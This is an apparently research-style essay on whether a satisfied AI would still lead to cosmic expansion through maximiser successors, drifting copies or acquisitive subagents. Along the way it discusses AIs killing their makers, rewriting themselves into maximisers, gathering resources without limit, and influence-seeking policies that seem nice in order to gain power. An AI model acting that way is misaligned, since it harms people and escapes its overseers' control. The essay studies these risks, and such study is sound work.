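# Whether a satisfied AI would still lead to cosmic expansion through its successors, subagents and copies

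## What it would take for a satisfied AI to lead to expansion

Cosmic expansion is the spread of a machine civilisation from its home planet to other stars, taking over matter and energy as it goes. The usual argument that a powerful AI would expand is that nearly every goal can be achieved a little better with more matter and energy, so an AI able to take them will do so. But some goals can be completely fulfilled with modest resources, and an AI with such a goal has no reason of its own to expand. It might still build successors, consist of parts with conflicting goals, or run as thousands of copies, and any of these could want more than the original did.

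Suppose an AI takes control of its planet and can get everything it cares about from the output of one power station. It runs the power station and leaves the other planets alone. The question is whether machines descended from it might nonetheless be spreading through the galaxy ten thousand years later.

### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal is satiable if a finite, fairly small amount of resources can fully satisfy it. Let x be the resources the AI controls and k the output of its one power station. Its utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how well they serve its goal, is then min(x, k), which rises with x until x reaches k and then stays constant.

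More resources always serve an insatiable goal a little better. The simplest example is a utility equal to x, the amount of resources, but utility can also level off as resources grow. If utility is x/(x + k), where k is the output of one power station, then one station gives the AI half of the upper limit, ninety-nine give it 99%, and a hundredth still adds a little. Such an AI would take a galaxy to raise its utility in the tenth decimal place, provided it gave up nothing it valued by doing so.

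Most agents have several goals at once, and one insatiable goal is enough to make the whole agent insatiable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who use the single power station as an example on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare it with a person's need for oxygen. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land hoards canisters. The wish to make the world better has no such stopping point, so a person who also has that wish is insatiable overall. Suppose an AI's utility is min(x, k) + εx, where ε is a tiny positive number. Until x reaches k, the power station matters far more than anything else. After that the first term stays constant, so the second term decides what the AI does with every further star, however small its weight.

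An agent can also have a satiable goal and never finish securing it. Suppose the power station has some chance p of failing, that failure would leave the AI with nothing, and that each unit of resources used for guards, spares and inspections halves the remaining risk. After r units, the AI's expected utility is k(1 − p/2^r). Ten units cut the risk by a factor of about 1,000, and twenty units cut it by a factor of about a million, but no number of units brings it to zero. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility (a maximiser) therefore keeps adding units. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could keep checking that the car really is red and building defences so that nobody ever paints it blue. If it wanted the car to stay red until the end of time, it would have to think about aliens who might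 arrive in millions of years.

The same point came up in 2012 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of these questions, in the comments on a post called *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One commenter imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It might stimulate everyone's pleasure centres, blow up the sun to complete the task, and switch itself off. Another replied that an AI trying to maximise its probability of success could easily send out probes to gather resources for checking that it had succeeded. A joke followed in which alien scientists capture a probe and discover that it was built to return to a star that exploded ten thousand years ago and confirm that the star was really gone.

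In both of these cases, the first AI itself expands, for its own reasons. Isolating the question about successors, subagents and copies requires assuming that neither case applies, so that every part of the first AI's goal levels off and the AI stops using resources to make success likelier once it is likely enough.

That is a strong assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would hold. They argue that the messier and more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them never levels off. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still gives some reason to take the satisfied AI seriously. He separates the claim that power would help an agent with its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and both from the far stronger claim that it will do so to a catastrophic degree. He observes that money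 would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

The bank analogy only partly applies to space. Concern for other people keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank, but an empty star system has nobody in it to harm. In both cases, though, finding something useful does not by itself imply pursuing as much of it as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares get from one to the other by assuming an agent that acts on any leftover preference, even a faint one. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents optimise their goals in this way. It remains an open question how probable a satisfied AI is, but we can work out what would follow from one without knowing the answer.

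A satisfied AI is not necessarily safe. It may have killed its makers while taking control, or because they lived where it began to build. That possibility makes the case relevant to a debate about astronomy.

### The Great Filter and the visibility objection

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that because space looks dead, any given piece of lifeless matter must have an astronomically low chance of ever giving rise to life that expands and lasts. He calls whatever makes the chance so low the Great Filter. In a later post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, he describes it as the sum of all the obstacles between dead matter and a civilisation that visibly expands, so it need not be a single event.

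Some of those obstacles may still lie ahead of humanity, and even a small share of them would make expansion unlikely. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, counts more than 10^20 visible stars that are billions of years old, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. The filter must therefore cut the odds of a star producing one by a factor of at least about 10^20. If a tenth of the filter, on a logarithmic scale, is still to come, it cuts humanity's chance of starting a wave of colonisation by a factor of 10^2, to below 1%.

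AI looks like a natural candidate for the part still to come. *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact with alien civilisations*, an article for general readers in The Conversation whose author also published a paper in *Acta Astronautica*, suggests that most civilisations may develop artificial superintelligence and not survive it.

Hanson had already objected to this in a parenthesis, writing that the disaster ahead cannot be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis (2015) started from that remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. He argued that an AI that destroyed its makers would explain their silence, but if it then spread between the stars, it would itself be the kind of expanding, lasting thing that astronomers fail to see. Katja Grace, who writes on the future of AI, had made the same argument in about 2010, in *SIA says AI is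 no big threat*. She pointed out that an AI that went on to reshape the reachable universe would mean our star had got through the entire filter.

If most of the filter lies ahead, expanding AIs should be rare, so anyone confident that civilisations like ours usually end in expanding AIs should think that most of the filter is behind us. Grace went further by using the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers share our situation. If an expanding AI lay in our future, we would have to be about the first civilisation in our part of the universe to come this far. Otherwise, many civilisations could be in our position, so the assumption favours a future without an expanding AI. The visibility objection does not depend on this extra step.

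Some commenters tried to answer the objection by supposing that the AIs expand at close to the speed of light. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy, a distance of about 100,000 light years, only a century behind the light of its own launch. Young civilisations would have almost no time to see it coming, and those it had already reached would no longer exist to observe anything. The reply under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* was that if such waves were common, they would have filled most of the available space long ago, and nearly all the civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the history of the universe than we do. This reply has force, but it depends on contested rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers.

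The other way around the objection is to suppose that the AI does not expand. A commenter in the same thread granted that astronomers would find no trace of an AI with no use for anything outside its own solar system, but doubted that this rescued the theory, since a filter has to work on every civilisation that reaches it. If AIs have even a modest tendency to consume whatever they can reach, some of them would have done so. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, makes the same complaint about any theory on which aliens merely lose interest in space, because we would notice if even one of a million civilisations spread.

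For AI to be the filter, the first AI on each planet must be satisfied, and everything descended from it must also stay at home for as long as it exists. Hanson's leading candidate for the future filter in *Our Likely Future Filter* faces a similar requirement, since it is a stable world government that would have to keep blocking expansion forever.

### Selection and choice

Many people who doubt that a satisfied AI and all its descendants could refrain from expanding have natural selection in mind. Selection requires variation, inheritance and differential growth. Members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents in the respects that vary, and some variants must multiply or gain resources faster than others because of those differences.

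This process doesn't require genes or animals. Out of a million copies of the satisfied AI, one could want to multiply because of some fault. Suppose it and its descendants double in number every thousand years while the number of other copies stays the same. After twenty thousand years there would be about a million of them, as many as all the others, even though the others are all still satisfied. The process fails if any of three conditions is missing. If all million copies are truly identical, it never starts. If a new copy's desire to multiply doesn't depend on its parent's, the growing line soon fills with satisfied members and stalls. And if some authority holds every line to the same size, wanting to multiply gives a copy no advantage.

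Selection requires a population, but a single agent's choice can also lead to expansion. The AI with the power station might decide to switch itself off and leave a caretaker with instructions to keep the station running for as long as possible. If the caretaker is a maximiser, it has a reason to collect fuel, spare parts and defences without limit. The expansion would then follow from one decision that was good by the first AI's own standards, without any rivals or copying errors.

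A safeguard against selection among copies may not prevent a poor choice of caretaker, and vice versa. A singleton, meaning a single decision-making authority that no rival can challenge, can suppress competition and therefore selection, but it can still pick the wrong caretaker. An AI that would never knowingly build a system that wants more resources than it does has addressed the caretaker problem, but its copies may still change in ways it did not choose.

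### Four routes to expansion

One route is for the satisfied AI to hand its work to a successor with an insatiable goal. This doesn't require a population. Of the three conditions, it needs only variation, and only once, because the successor must differ from its maker. The standard worry is about satisficers, agents that accept any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, because building a maximiser may be one such action.

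Expansion could also come from competition among subagents, the parts of a larger mind that pursue their own aims. Once the contented parts have what they want, the most acquisitive part may gain control of whatever remains. This requires variation among the parts and differential growth, here in their influence over the whole. It requires only a weak form of inheritance, in which a part that gains influence keeps the same aim from one decision to the next but doesn't have to reproduce.

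Drift across copies is slower. Copies of the AI run separately, have different experiences or pick up errors, and their values gradually move away from the original's. Variation and inheritance are enough for these changes to accumulate, but they don't give the changes a direction, so a population could drift towards wanting less as easily as towards wanting more. Drift would regularly make expansionary values common only if there were also differential growth.

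The last route is an escaped variant, a single successor or copy with expansionary values that leaves home before anything stops it. This route requires all three conditions, but the variation has to happen only once, and every other copy of the AI can remain satisfied. The variant's descendants must keep wanting to expand, and they outgrow the population at home because that population isn't trying to grow.

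## The view that satisfied agents delegate to agents that are never satisfied

Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short LessWrong post, that a satisficer, an agent that only has to reach a threshold, can do so most easily in ways that include turning itself into a maximiser. The same reasoning applies if it builds a maximiser and leaves itself as it is. Armstrong therefore thought that some people who worry about maximisers were mistaken to hope that a satisficer would be safer because it would do a moderate amount of work and then stop. The comments on the post contain much of what people have since said for and against his argument.

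### Why a maximiser is always good enough

Armstrong's example is a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. Expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 90% chance of ten paperclips and a 10% chance of none exactly meets the threshold, and the satisficer stops once it has those odds. An ordinary maximiser would go on to turn everything within reach into paperclips, and a maximiser whose utility stopped rising at ten would keep recounting the ones it had.

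Now compare two situations that differ only in whether the agent in charge maximises a utility U or satisfices it. The maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected U. The satisficer sometimes takes a different one, and expected U is then lower. Writing E for expected value, this gives

E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists].

Suppose the satisficer has found a plan that would reach its threshold. It could carry out the plan itself, or create a maximiser of U to carry out the same plan or a better one. By the inequality, the maximiser will do at least as well, so creating it also reaches the threshold. If the plan is long and complicated, and the satisficer is good at rewriting its own code, rewriting itself as a maximiser is easier. Armstrong concluded that unless programmers find a very good way to ban every version of this move, we should assume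 that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

He allowed an exception for cases where other agents might punish an agent specifically for being a maximiser. One commenter similarly thought a satisficer might keep its demands modest because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. This exception matters little for the AI with the power station, which already controls its planet and faces no opponents there.

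The inequality shows that creating a maximiser is good enough for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer has a reason to create one if it can already reach its threshold. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which it can't. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough. Her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and get 10, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser, which raises her expected utility to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

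Armstrong added the case to his post, but it depends on Sally making her decisions one at a time. Other commenters pointed out that an agent that chose a whole strategy in advance and kept to it would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips, without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. More precisely, it has to behave like one only when no other strategy reaches its threshold. Another comment noted that when several strategies reach the threshold, the agent can still choose between them however it did before. If Sally's threshold had been 8.5, she would not have needed to rewrite herself.

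### Servants that carry on after their maker is satisfied

Tim Tyler thought Armstrong had identified the wrong danger. He commented that satisficers find it useful to build a maximiser more than they want to become one, and that this "maximising resource-gathering minion" may carry on unsupervised once its maker is satisfied. Another commenter added that the agent a satisficer builds need not be a maximiser, since a paperclip machine that builds copies of itself could be extremely dangerous without maximising anything.

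In *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009), Tyler asks how to build a machine that switches itself off at a set time or when its task is complete, and finds that the hard part is deciding what counts as the machine. We usually think of a person as ending at the skin, but a machine can build other machines and subcontract its work. Its owners might switch it off and then face "an army of its minions and hired help" still working on the original task. The machine would have good reasons to build that army, since helpers would make it more powerful and harder to disable by attacking one place.

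The choice of how far ahead the machine should look also poses a dilemma. If it cares about the world after its switch-off date, it has a reason to leave subagents behind to manage that world, like the AI that switches itself off and leaves a caretaker at its power station. If it cares about nothing after, say, 2100, it has no reason to prevent its waste from poisoning the planet in 2101.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about laziness in *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on their book's website. They imagine someone who hates doing more work than necessary and sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do it all. They argue that even a superintelligence that didn't mind work, and simply stopped once the job was done, would probably find building such a mind just as easy as doing the job. It also wouldn't object to "curing" its own laziness if there were an easy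 enough way to do it. They conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

In a longer page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could penalise an AI for doing too much, and that it might then turn down some offers to build hard-working servants. They predict that this would be a superficial fix that would not last in an AI capable of curing cancer and of modifying itself. Their main reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. The second rule is longer, but we can't infer from that how strongly training or self-modification would favour the shorter one, and they offer no experiment that measures it.

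Jemal Young has questioned whether any evidence supports the general worry. In a February 2026 LessWrong question, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Young suggested that open-ended goals might come from training on open-ended tasks, or from rewards with no end point and no penalty for taking longer. But Young commented that developers already train models to be helpful and the models "stop just fine", and that the idea of an AI becoming a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty had no empirical grounding so far. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who treats the argument as established, but it is weaker as evidence that the argument is wrong, because seeing a model stop after answering a question doesn't show what it would do if it could hand the question to a more persistent successor.

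### What exactly levels off

Sally wants paperclips and always values ten above nine, but her decision rule stops at nine. The AI with the power station, by contrast, has a goal that can be fully satisfied. Several of Armstrong's commenters thought he had missed this difference. It is clearest in whether an agent applies its limit before or after taking the average.

Let x be the number of paperclips. One kind of agent caps the average at 9, so it scores a plan at min(E[x], 9). Another caps each outcome before averaging, so it scores a plan at E[min(x, 9)]. Suppose a gamble has a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none. The average is 10 paperclips, so the agent that caps the average gives the gamble a full score of 9, even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The agent that caps each outcome scores the gamble at 9 × 10^-100 and would much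 rather have nine paperclips for certain. A maximiser of x would choose the gamble over nine certain paperclips, since 10 is more than 9. An agent that caps each outcome would therefore be making a terrible mistake if it delegated to a maximiser of x.

The same change removes Sally's reason to rewrite herself. If ten paperclips are worth no more to her than nine, her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 whichever way she plays after winning the toss.

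The AI with the power station has utility min(x, k), which caps the value of each outcome. Armstrong's inequality still applies with U set to min(x, k), but the maximiser this AI might create would have the goal of one power station and no more. This rules out the crudest version of the argument, in which a satisfied AI builds one that values owning the galaxy for its own sake. Expansion is still possible because the new AI could have exactly the same goal as its maker but, unlike its maker, be unwilling to stop once success is likely enough. That alone could lead it to gather fuel, spare parts and defences from other stars.

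Passing on only part of the goal to a subagent would cause a different problem. One commenter told Armstrong that an agent wanting enough of several things could ruin its chances of getting one by maximising another. Armstrong replied that an agent that wants U1 to exceed N1 and U2 to exceed N2 could combine the two goals by aiming for a positive value of min(U1 − N1, U2 − N2). A subagent that maximised this measure would pursue both goals, but one built only to run a power station would have no reason to protect anything else the original agent valued.

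### Indifference and the choice between good-enough plans

A satisfied AI may have no reason either to avoid or to prefer an open-ended servant, meaning one that keeps acquiring resources as long as they make success any more likely. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared a certainty of 20 paperclips with a 90% chance of an astronomically large number and a 10% chance of none, and expected a satisficer to choose the certainty. The reply was that both options are above the threshold, so the satisficer is indifferent and needs a rule for breaking the tie. A satisficer with a low threshold faces such ties almost all the time, whereas a maximiser seldom does.

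Adding requirements to the definition can lead to stranger behavior. Suppose the satisficer must also never let its expected utility fall below the threshold in future. One reply in the thread pointed out that it could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

Armstrong put more weight on this gap in the definition in a March 2015 post, *Defining a limited satisficer*. He noted that many people picture a satisficer as an agent that makes as little effort as it can and leaves the rest of the world alone, although the usual definition requires neither. He proposed adding explicit conditions. A proper satisficer shouldn't make large changes for small gains, its existence should make little difference to an agent with an unrelated goal, and it shouldn't effectively help a maximiser of its own goal. The last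 condition would directly prevent it from building an open-ended servant, if anyone could define effective help precisely enough. Armstrong also proposed that the satisficer shouldn't effectively resist an agent trying to minimise the satisficer's goal, so a power station run by such a satisficer might be easy to sabotage.

A commenter suggested that the satisficer could consider its plans in order of effort and harmful side effects, and take the first one that was good enough. An AI keeping a room at the right brightness would try adjusting the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. Delegation can defeat this approach if the order counts only the AI's own effort. If building a servant takes the AI an afternoon and running the station takes it a million years, the servant comes first. The order therefore has to account for whatever the servant will do as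 well. Tyler had similarly proposed making the machine treat its servants as part of its own body, so that switching itself off means switching them off too.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a general definition of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal were simple or dangerous. Without a constraint like this, the outcome depends on which acceptable plan the satisficer happens to choose.

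### What happens if the choice is random

Alexander Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power, even setting aside whether they would build a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a general proof that doesn't assume the agent chooses the best option. They illustrate it with Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. If a set of preferences ranks death highest, swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a set that ranks the cherry highest, and swapping the values of death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple highest. Preferences that favour staying alive therefore outnumber those that favour dying by at least two to one.

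The proof requires the agent's decisions to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its preferences in this way can move its choice from death to survival. A rule that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost isn't retargetable. Turner's forum post with the same title as the paper includes satisficers among the agents covered. A small calculation shows why they behave so much like maximisers. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. A maximiser chooses a fruit in four of them. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 that chooses at random between acceptable outcomes finds death acceptable in four cases, and in those it chooses death half the time. It therefore gets a fruit two thirds of the time overall, the same as the maximiser.

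Thorstad has criticised the earlier theorem about optimal agents that this work builds on, and his criticisms largely apply here too. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but Thorstad points out that the agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He compares this with deciding whether to help an old lady across the street. He could also rob, blackmail or murder her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one.

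This objection is strong against any attempt to predict what goal an AI will have. It is weaker against a satisficer that actually chooses at random, because the odds then depend on which plans the agent finds acceptable. If a million of those plans begin by acquiring a second star system and ten don't, the agent will almost certainly acquire a second system.

But the result depends on how we count the plans. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy, or sensible agents would treat all those states as much the same, and the number of states is a poor guide to what they would do. Likewise, we could split "run the station and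 stay at home" into a million slightly different plans and reverse the odds in the example above. A real AI would also find its plans by searching, which needn't give each plan an equal chance. Turner's result is a good reason not to assume that a low threshold makes an agent modest, but we can't use it to work out how often a satisfied AI would expand.

### Agents that rule out maximising

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2017 with *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, which traced the weakness of ordinary satisficers to the difference between > and ≥. A maximiser chooses whichever policy has the higher expected utility. A satisficer only needs expected utility to reach a threshold, so the policy with the higher expected utility is always at least as acceptable to it. A satisficer can therefore accept a maximising policy, but a maximiser can't accept one that merely reaches the threshold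 when a better one is available.

To change this, he added an upper limit. The doubly bounded satisficer in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* has two bounds, q and r, and tries to keep expected utility between them. Suppose it will be shown two random numbers between 0 and 1, and its utility will be the one it chooses. Always taking the larger number gives an average of ⅔, and choosing at random gives ½. If the bounds are just below and just above ½, choosing at random keeps expected utility between them, but maximising doesn't.

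Such an agent can behave oddly. In another of Armstrong's examples, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. If it has to fix its choices in advance, without randomising, it can succeed by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These choices are circular, but their average utility is exactly 5. Any consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average outside the permitted range, so no maximiser would make these choices, whatever its utility function.

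An agent can reject maximising as a policy and still build a maximiser. Suppose a maximiser would almost certainly achieve a utility of 1, doing nothing would achieve 0, and the agent wants an expected utility between 0.45 and 0.55. It can toss a coin, build the maximiser on heads, and do nothing on tails. Its expected utility is then about 0.5, but half of all such agents would release a maximiser. Armstrong recognised the general problem that these agents can mix an extremely optimised policy with a deliberately inefficient one. He said in the comments that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect.

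The later paper *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies agents that keep the expected total of several measures within a target set, then use performance and safety criteria to choose between the policies that succeed. The choice between acceptable plans is then at least not left to chance. To address the delegation problem, one of those criteria would have to count against a plan for what its subagents do after the target has been met.

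### Choosing a servant

The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much foresight would help. Suppose the AI wants its power station to keep running. It can run the station itself, build a servant that stops acquiring resources once the station is secure, or build an open-ended servant.

| Who runs the station | Chance of success, ignoring seizure | Chance of success with a 1% risk of seizure |
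|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A servant that stops | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| An open-ended servant | 0.999 | about 0.989 |

An AI that looks only at the middle column and wants the best chance of success will build the open-ended servant. Suppose this servant has a 1% chance of later seizing something its maker needs, which would count as failure. Its chance of success falls to 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989, making the servant that stops the better choice. The two are equal when the risk of seizure is about 0.9%, so a small danger to the maker can change the decision.

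That helps only if the AI cares which option is better. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 accepts all three options, before and after it learns about the risk. Learning about the risk would make it reject the open-ended servant and accept the one that stops only if its threshold were between 0.989 and 0.99. Its willingness to settle for good enough keeps it from expanding itself, but also makes it less careful about what it builds. Foresight does more to protect an AI that maximises when it chooses its servants, or at least breaks ties in favour of the best chance of success.

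If the stopping mechanism sometimes fails at the wrong moment and lowers the servant's chance of success from 0.99 to 0.985, the open-ended servant is again the better choice, even with the risk of seizure. Tyler thought that building machines that stop was a fairly manageable engineering problem. He suggested putting a machine into a quiet state before switching it off. In that state it gains utility only by not doing its previous work, so it has a reason to call off its subcontractors. A commenter under Armstrong's post was less optimistic, calling it "very tricky" to write a rule against releasing a maximiser "or something similar". The AI would also have to correctly estimate the risk of seizure by a servant that might be cleverer than itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this situation, in which an agent designs a more intelligent successor.

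The bigger limitation is that the last column counts only harm to the maker. An open-ended servant could settle a thousand star systems, store spare parts in all of them and never interfere with the power station. Its maker would lose nothing, so the chance of success would return to 0.999. An AI could foresee all of this and still build the servant, unless it also cared about what happened to the other star systems or counted its servants' acquisitions as its own.

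A long-lived AI would also make this choice many times. If each new servant had an independent one in a thousand chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one of a thousand servants was open-ended would be about 63%. An AI that thoroughly tested one design and reused it would face far fewer independent risks, but any fault in that design would appear in every servant it built.

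## The view that the most acquisitive part of a mind takes what is left over

An AI that never builds a servant with open-ended goals may still have a weak open-ended drive of its own. On this view, that drive determines how the AI uses all the resources its other drives don't need.

Two arguments support this view. The simpler one treats a drive as a term in the AI's utility function, and the insatiable term gets the surplus because more resources would not increase any other term. The other argument treats drives as competing subagents whose influence can grow, so those that seek influence end up with most of it.

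### One insatiable drive among ten

A small calculation shows how lopsided the result can be when, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a single preference never levels off. Suppose an AI has ten drives. One unit of resources fully satisfies each of the first nine, and nothing ever fully satisfies the tenth. If drive i gets xᵢ units, the AI's utility is

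min(x₁, 1) + … + min(x₉, 1) + εx₁₀,

where ε is a small positive number. With a million units to share out, the AI first gives one unit to each of the nine, because a unit adds 1 to its utility there and only ε if it goes to the tenth. That leaves 999,991 units, which only the tenth drive can use, so it gets 99.999% of the total. The result is the same whether ε is a half or one in a billion.

The tenth drive's share depends on the total. With R units available, its share is 1 − 9/R, which is 10% of ten units and 91% of a hundred. Someone who studied this AI when it controlled only ten units would see it spend nine tenths of them on modest aims, and might reasonably conclude that it was nearly satisfied.

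*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers give AIs the cheap things they want. It considers a similar case, in which an AI's motivation is 90% cheap to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Satisfying the cheap part makes the AI essentially 100% ambitious, much as people who oppose a regime have more time to organise a rebellion once they have enough to eat. But the AI could still lose the things that satisfy its cheap drives, so it would be much more afraid of being caught than one that had only ever been ambitious.

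To put numbers on that exception, let ε be one in a billion, and suppose expansion would bring in a million units but has some chance of destroying everything the AI has. Success adds 0.001 to its utility, while failure removes the 9 contributed by the nine satisfied drives, so the AI will expand only if the chance of disaster is below about one in 9,000. If expansion would bring in a trillion units, success adds 1,000, and the AI will accept a risk of up to about 99%. Satisfied drives can therefore outweigh a faint insatiable one when expansion is dangerous and the possible gain is small. This offers little reassurance about an AI that has no opponents on its planet and a whole galaxy within reach, because its risk is low and its possible gain is large.

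All this assumes that the AI has an insatiable drive. If it had fifty drives, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable drive would be 92%. But drives from the same training process are unlikely to be independent, and a process that reliably produced satiable drives could produce fifty without producing an insatiable one. Young, who asked on LessWrong where open-ended goals would come from, thought training on limited tasks was very unlikely to produce one by accident. The goal would have to persist after the task ended, do better in training than simpler rules, and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

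A commenter replied to Young's question that it would be odder for a capable mind not to care about the wider world. Having no preference between two options is unusual, because a single reason on either side is enough to create one. The commenter imagined a person discovering that they live in a simulation. That person would care whether anyone switched off the computer running it, although neither evolution nor experience had trained them to think about anything outside. This makes it plausible that an AI would have some preference about distant stars, but not that the preference would be insatiable. The AI might want one unstable star dealt with and have no interest in the rest.

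### Parts that gain influence by seeking it

The competitive argument is that a faint drive may grow stronger, whereas the sum holds ε constant. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a well-known version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that once patterns that seek to expand their own influence appear in a large, complex system, they tend to gain influence and can come to dominate it, unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. His examples of such patterns are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

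Christiano was mainly worried about machine learning, in which training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that perform well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation will also perform well, because good performance is how it gains influence. Testing for good character may not help, since giving more power to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for a system that seeks power. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would find such policies, though he thought it very plausible that it would find them by default. His argument applies both to patterns inside one computer and to firms in an economy, so it could apply to the parts of a satisfied AI that compete for its spare energy and computing time.

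Even a small difference in reinvestment can have a large effect. Suppose two parts of the AI control some resources, which yield returns each period in proportion to their amount, as a seed crop does. One part spends half of its returns on its own aim and reinvests the rest. A more acquisitive part reinvests 90%. Whatever the rate of return, the ratio of the acquisitive part's resources to the other's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each period. If the acquisitive part starts with a millionth as much, it is ahead by the 24th period, since 1.8^24 is about 1.3 million, and eight periods later it has more than 99% of the total.

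Seed crops are an extreme case because the whole stock turns over every season. If both parts keep their capital and reinvest only out of a 10% yield, the acquisitive part gains by a factor of about 1.04 (1.09/1.05) each period and takes about 370 periods to catch up. The outcome is the same, but the rest of the mind has much longer to notice.

### Which investors end up owning a market

In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out which investors this kind of selection favours, a result they later summarised in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). In their model, each investor follows a fixed rule, which need not be rational, for how much of their wealth to save and how to spread the savings over assets that each pay out in only one possible state of the world. If one investor's rule gives the highest expected growth in their share of total wealth, that investor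 eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were trading. An investor achieves this growth by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings between assets according to the true probabilities.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives a survival index for investors who maximise expected utility. The index is log β minus a measure of how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. β is the investor's discount factor, the weight they put on consumption next period compared with consumption now, so a more patient investor has a higher β. Any investor whose index is below the highest one eventually vanishes from the market.

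Suppose a fair coin decides which assets pay out. One investor knows the coin is fair and has a β of 0.95, which gives an index of −0.051. Another wrongly thinks it lands heads 60% of the time but has a β of 0.98, which gives an index of −0.041. The mistaken investor takes over the market because their greater patience outweighs the error. If they instead thought the coin landed heads 70% of the time, their index would be −0.107, and the investor with correct beliefs would take over.

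In this model, selection favours patience and accuracy, which are not the same as having an insatiable goal. A drive to make paperclips that turns every scrap of steel into paperclips at once is insatiable, but it reinvests nothing and so quickly loses ground. A satiable drive that controls 1,000 units, uses one and reinvests the other 999 as protection against accidents has a savings rate of 99.9%. The competitive argument implies that the part most willing to put off using its resources will win, and that part could have almost any goal. However, if a drive is satisfied and further protection against accidents no longer matters to its goal, it has no reason to reinvest its surplus.

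Two of the theorem's assumptions may not fit a satisfied AI. Blume and Easley assume that every investor always prefers more consumption, so nobody in their market is ever satisfied. They also assume that the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits, so one investor can gain the whole market only by pushing the others towards zero. If the AI can expand into space, its total resources can grow, and a satisfied part can keep its one unit forever while its share of the total shrinks to almost nothing.

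Blume and Easley's survey also includes a closer parallel, Condie's (2008) study of investors so wary of unknown odds that they judge each portfolio by its worst case over a range of probabilities. When the economy's total output is certain, these investors can survive alongside investors with correct beliefs by holding a riskless portfolio, but they have no effect on prices. A satisfied drive might survive similarly, with its power station secure but no influence over the rest of the galaxy.

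### Which part writes the successor's goals

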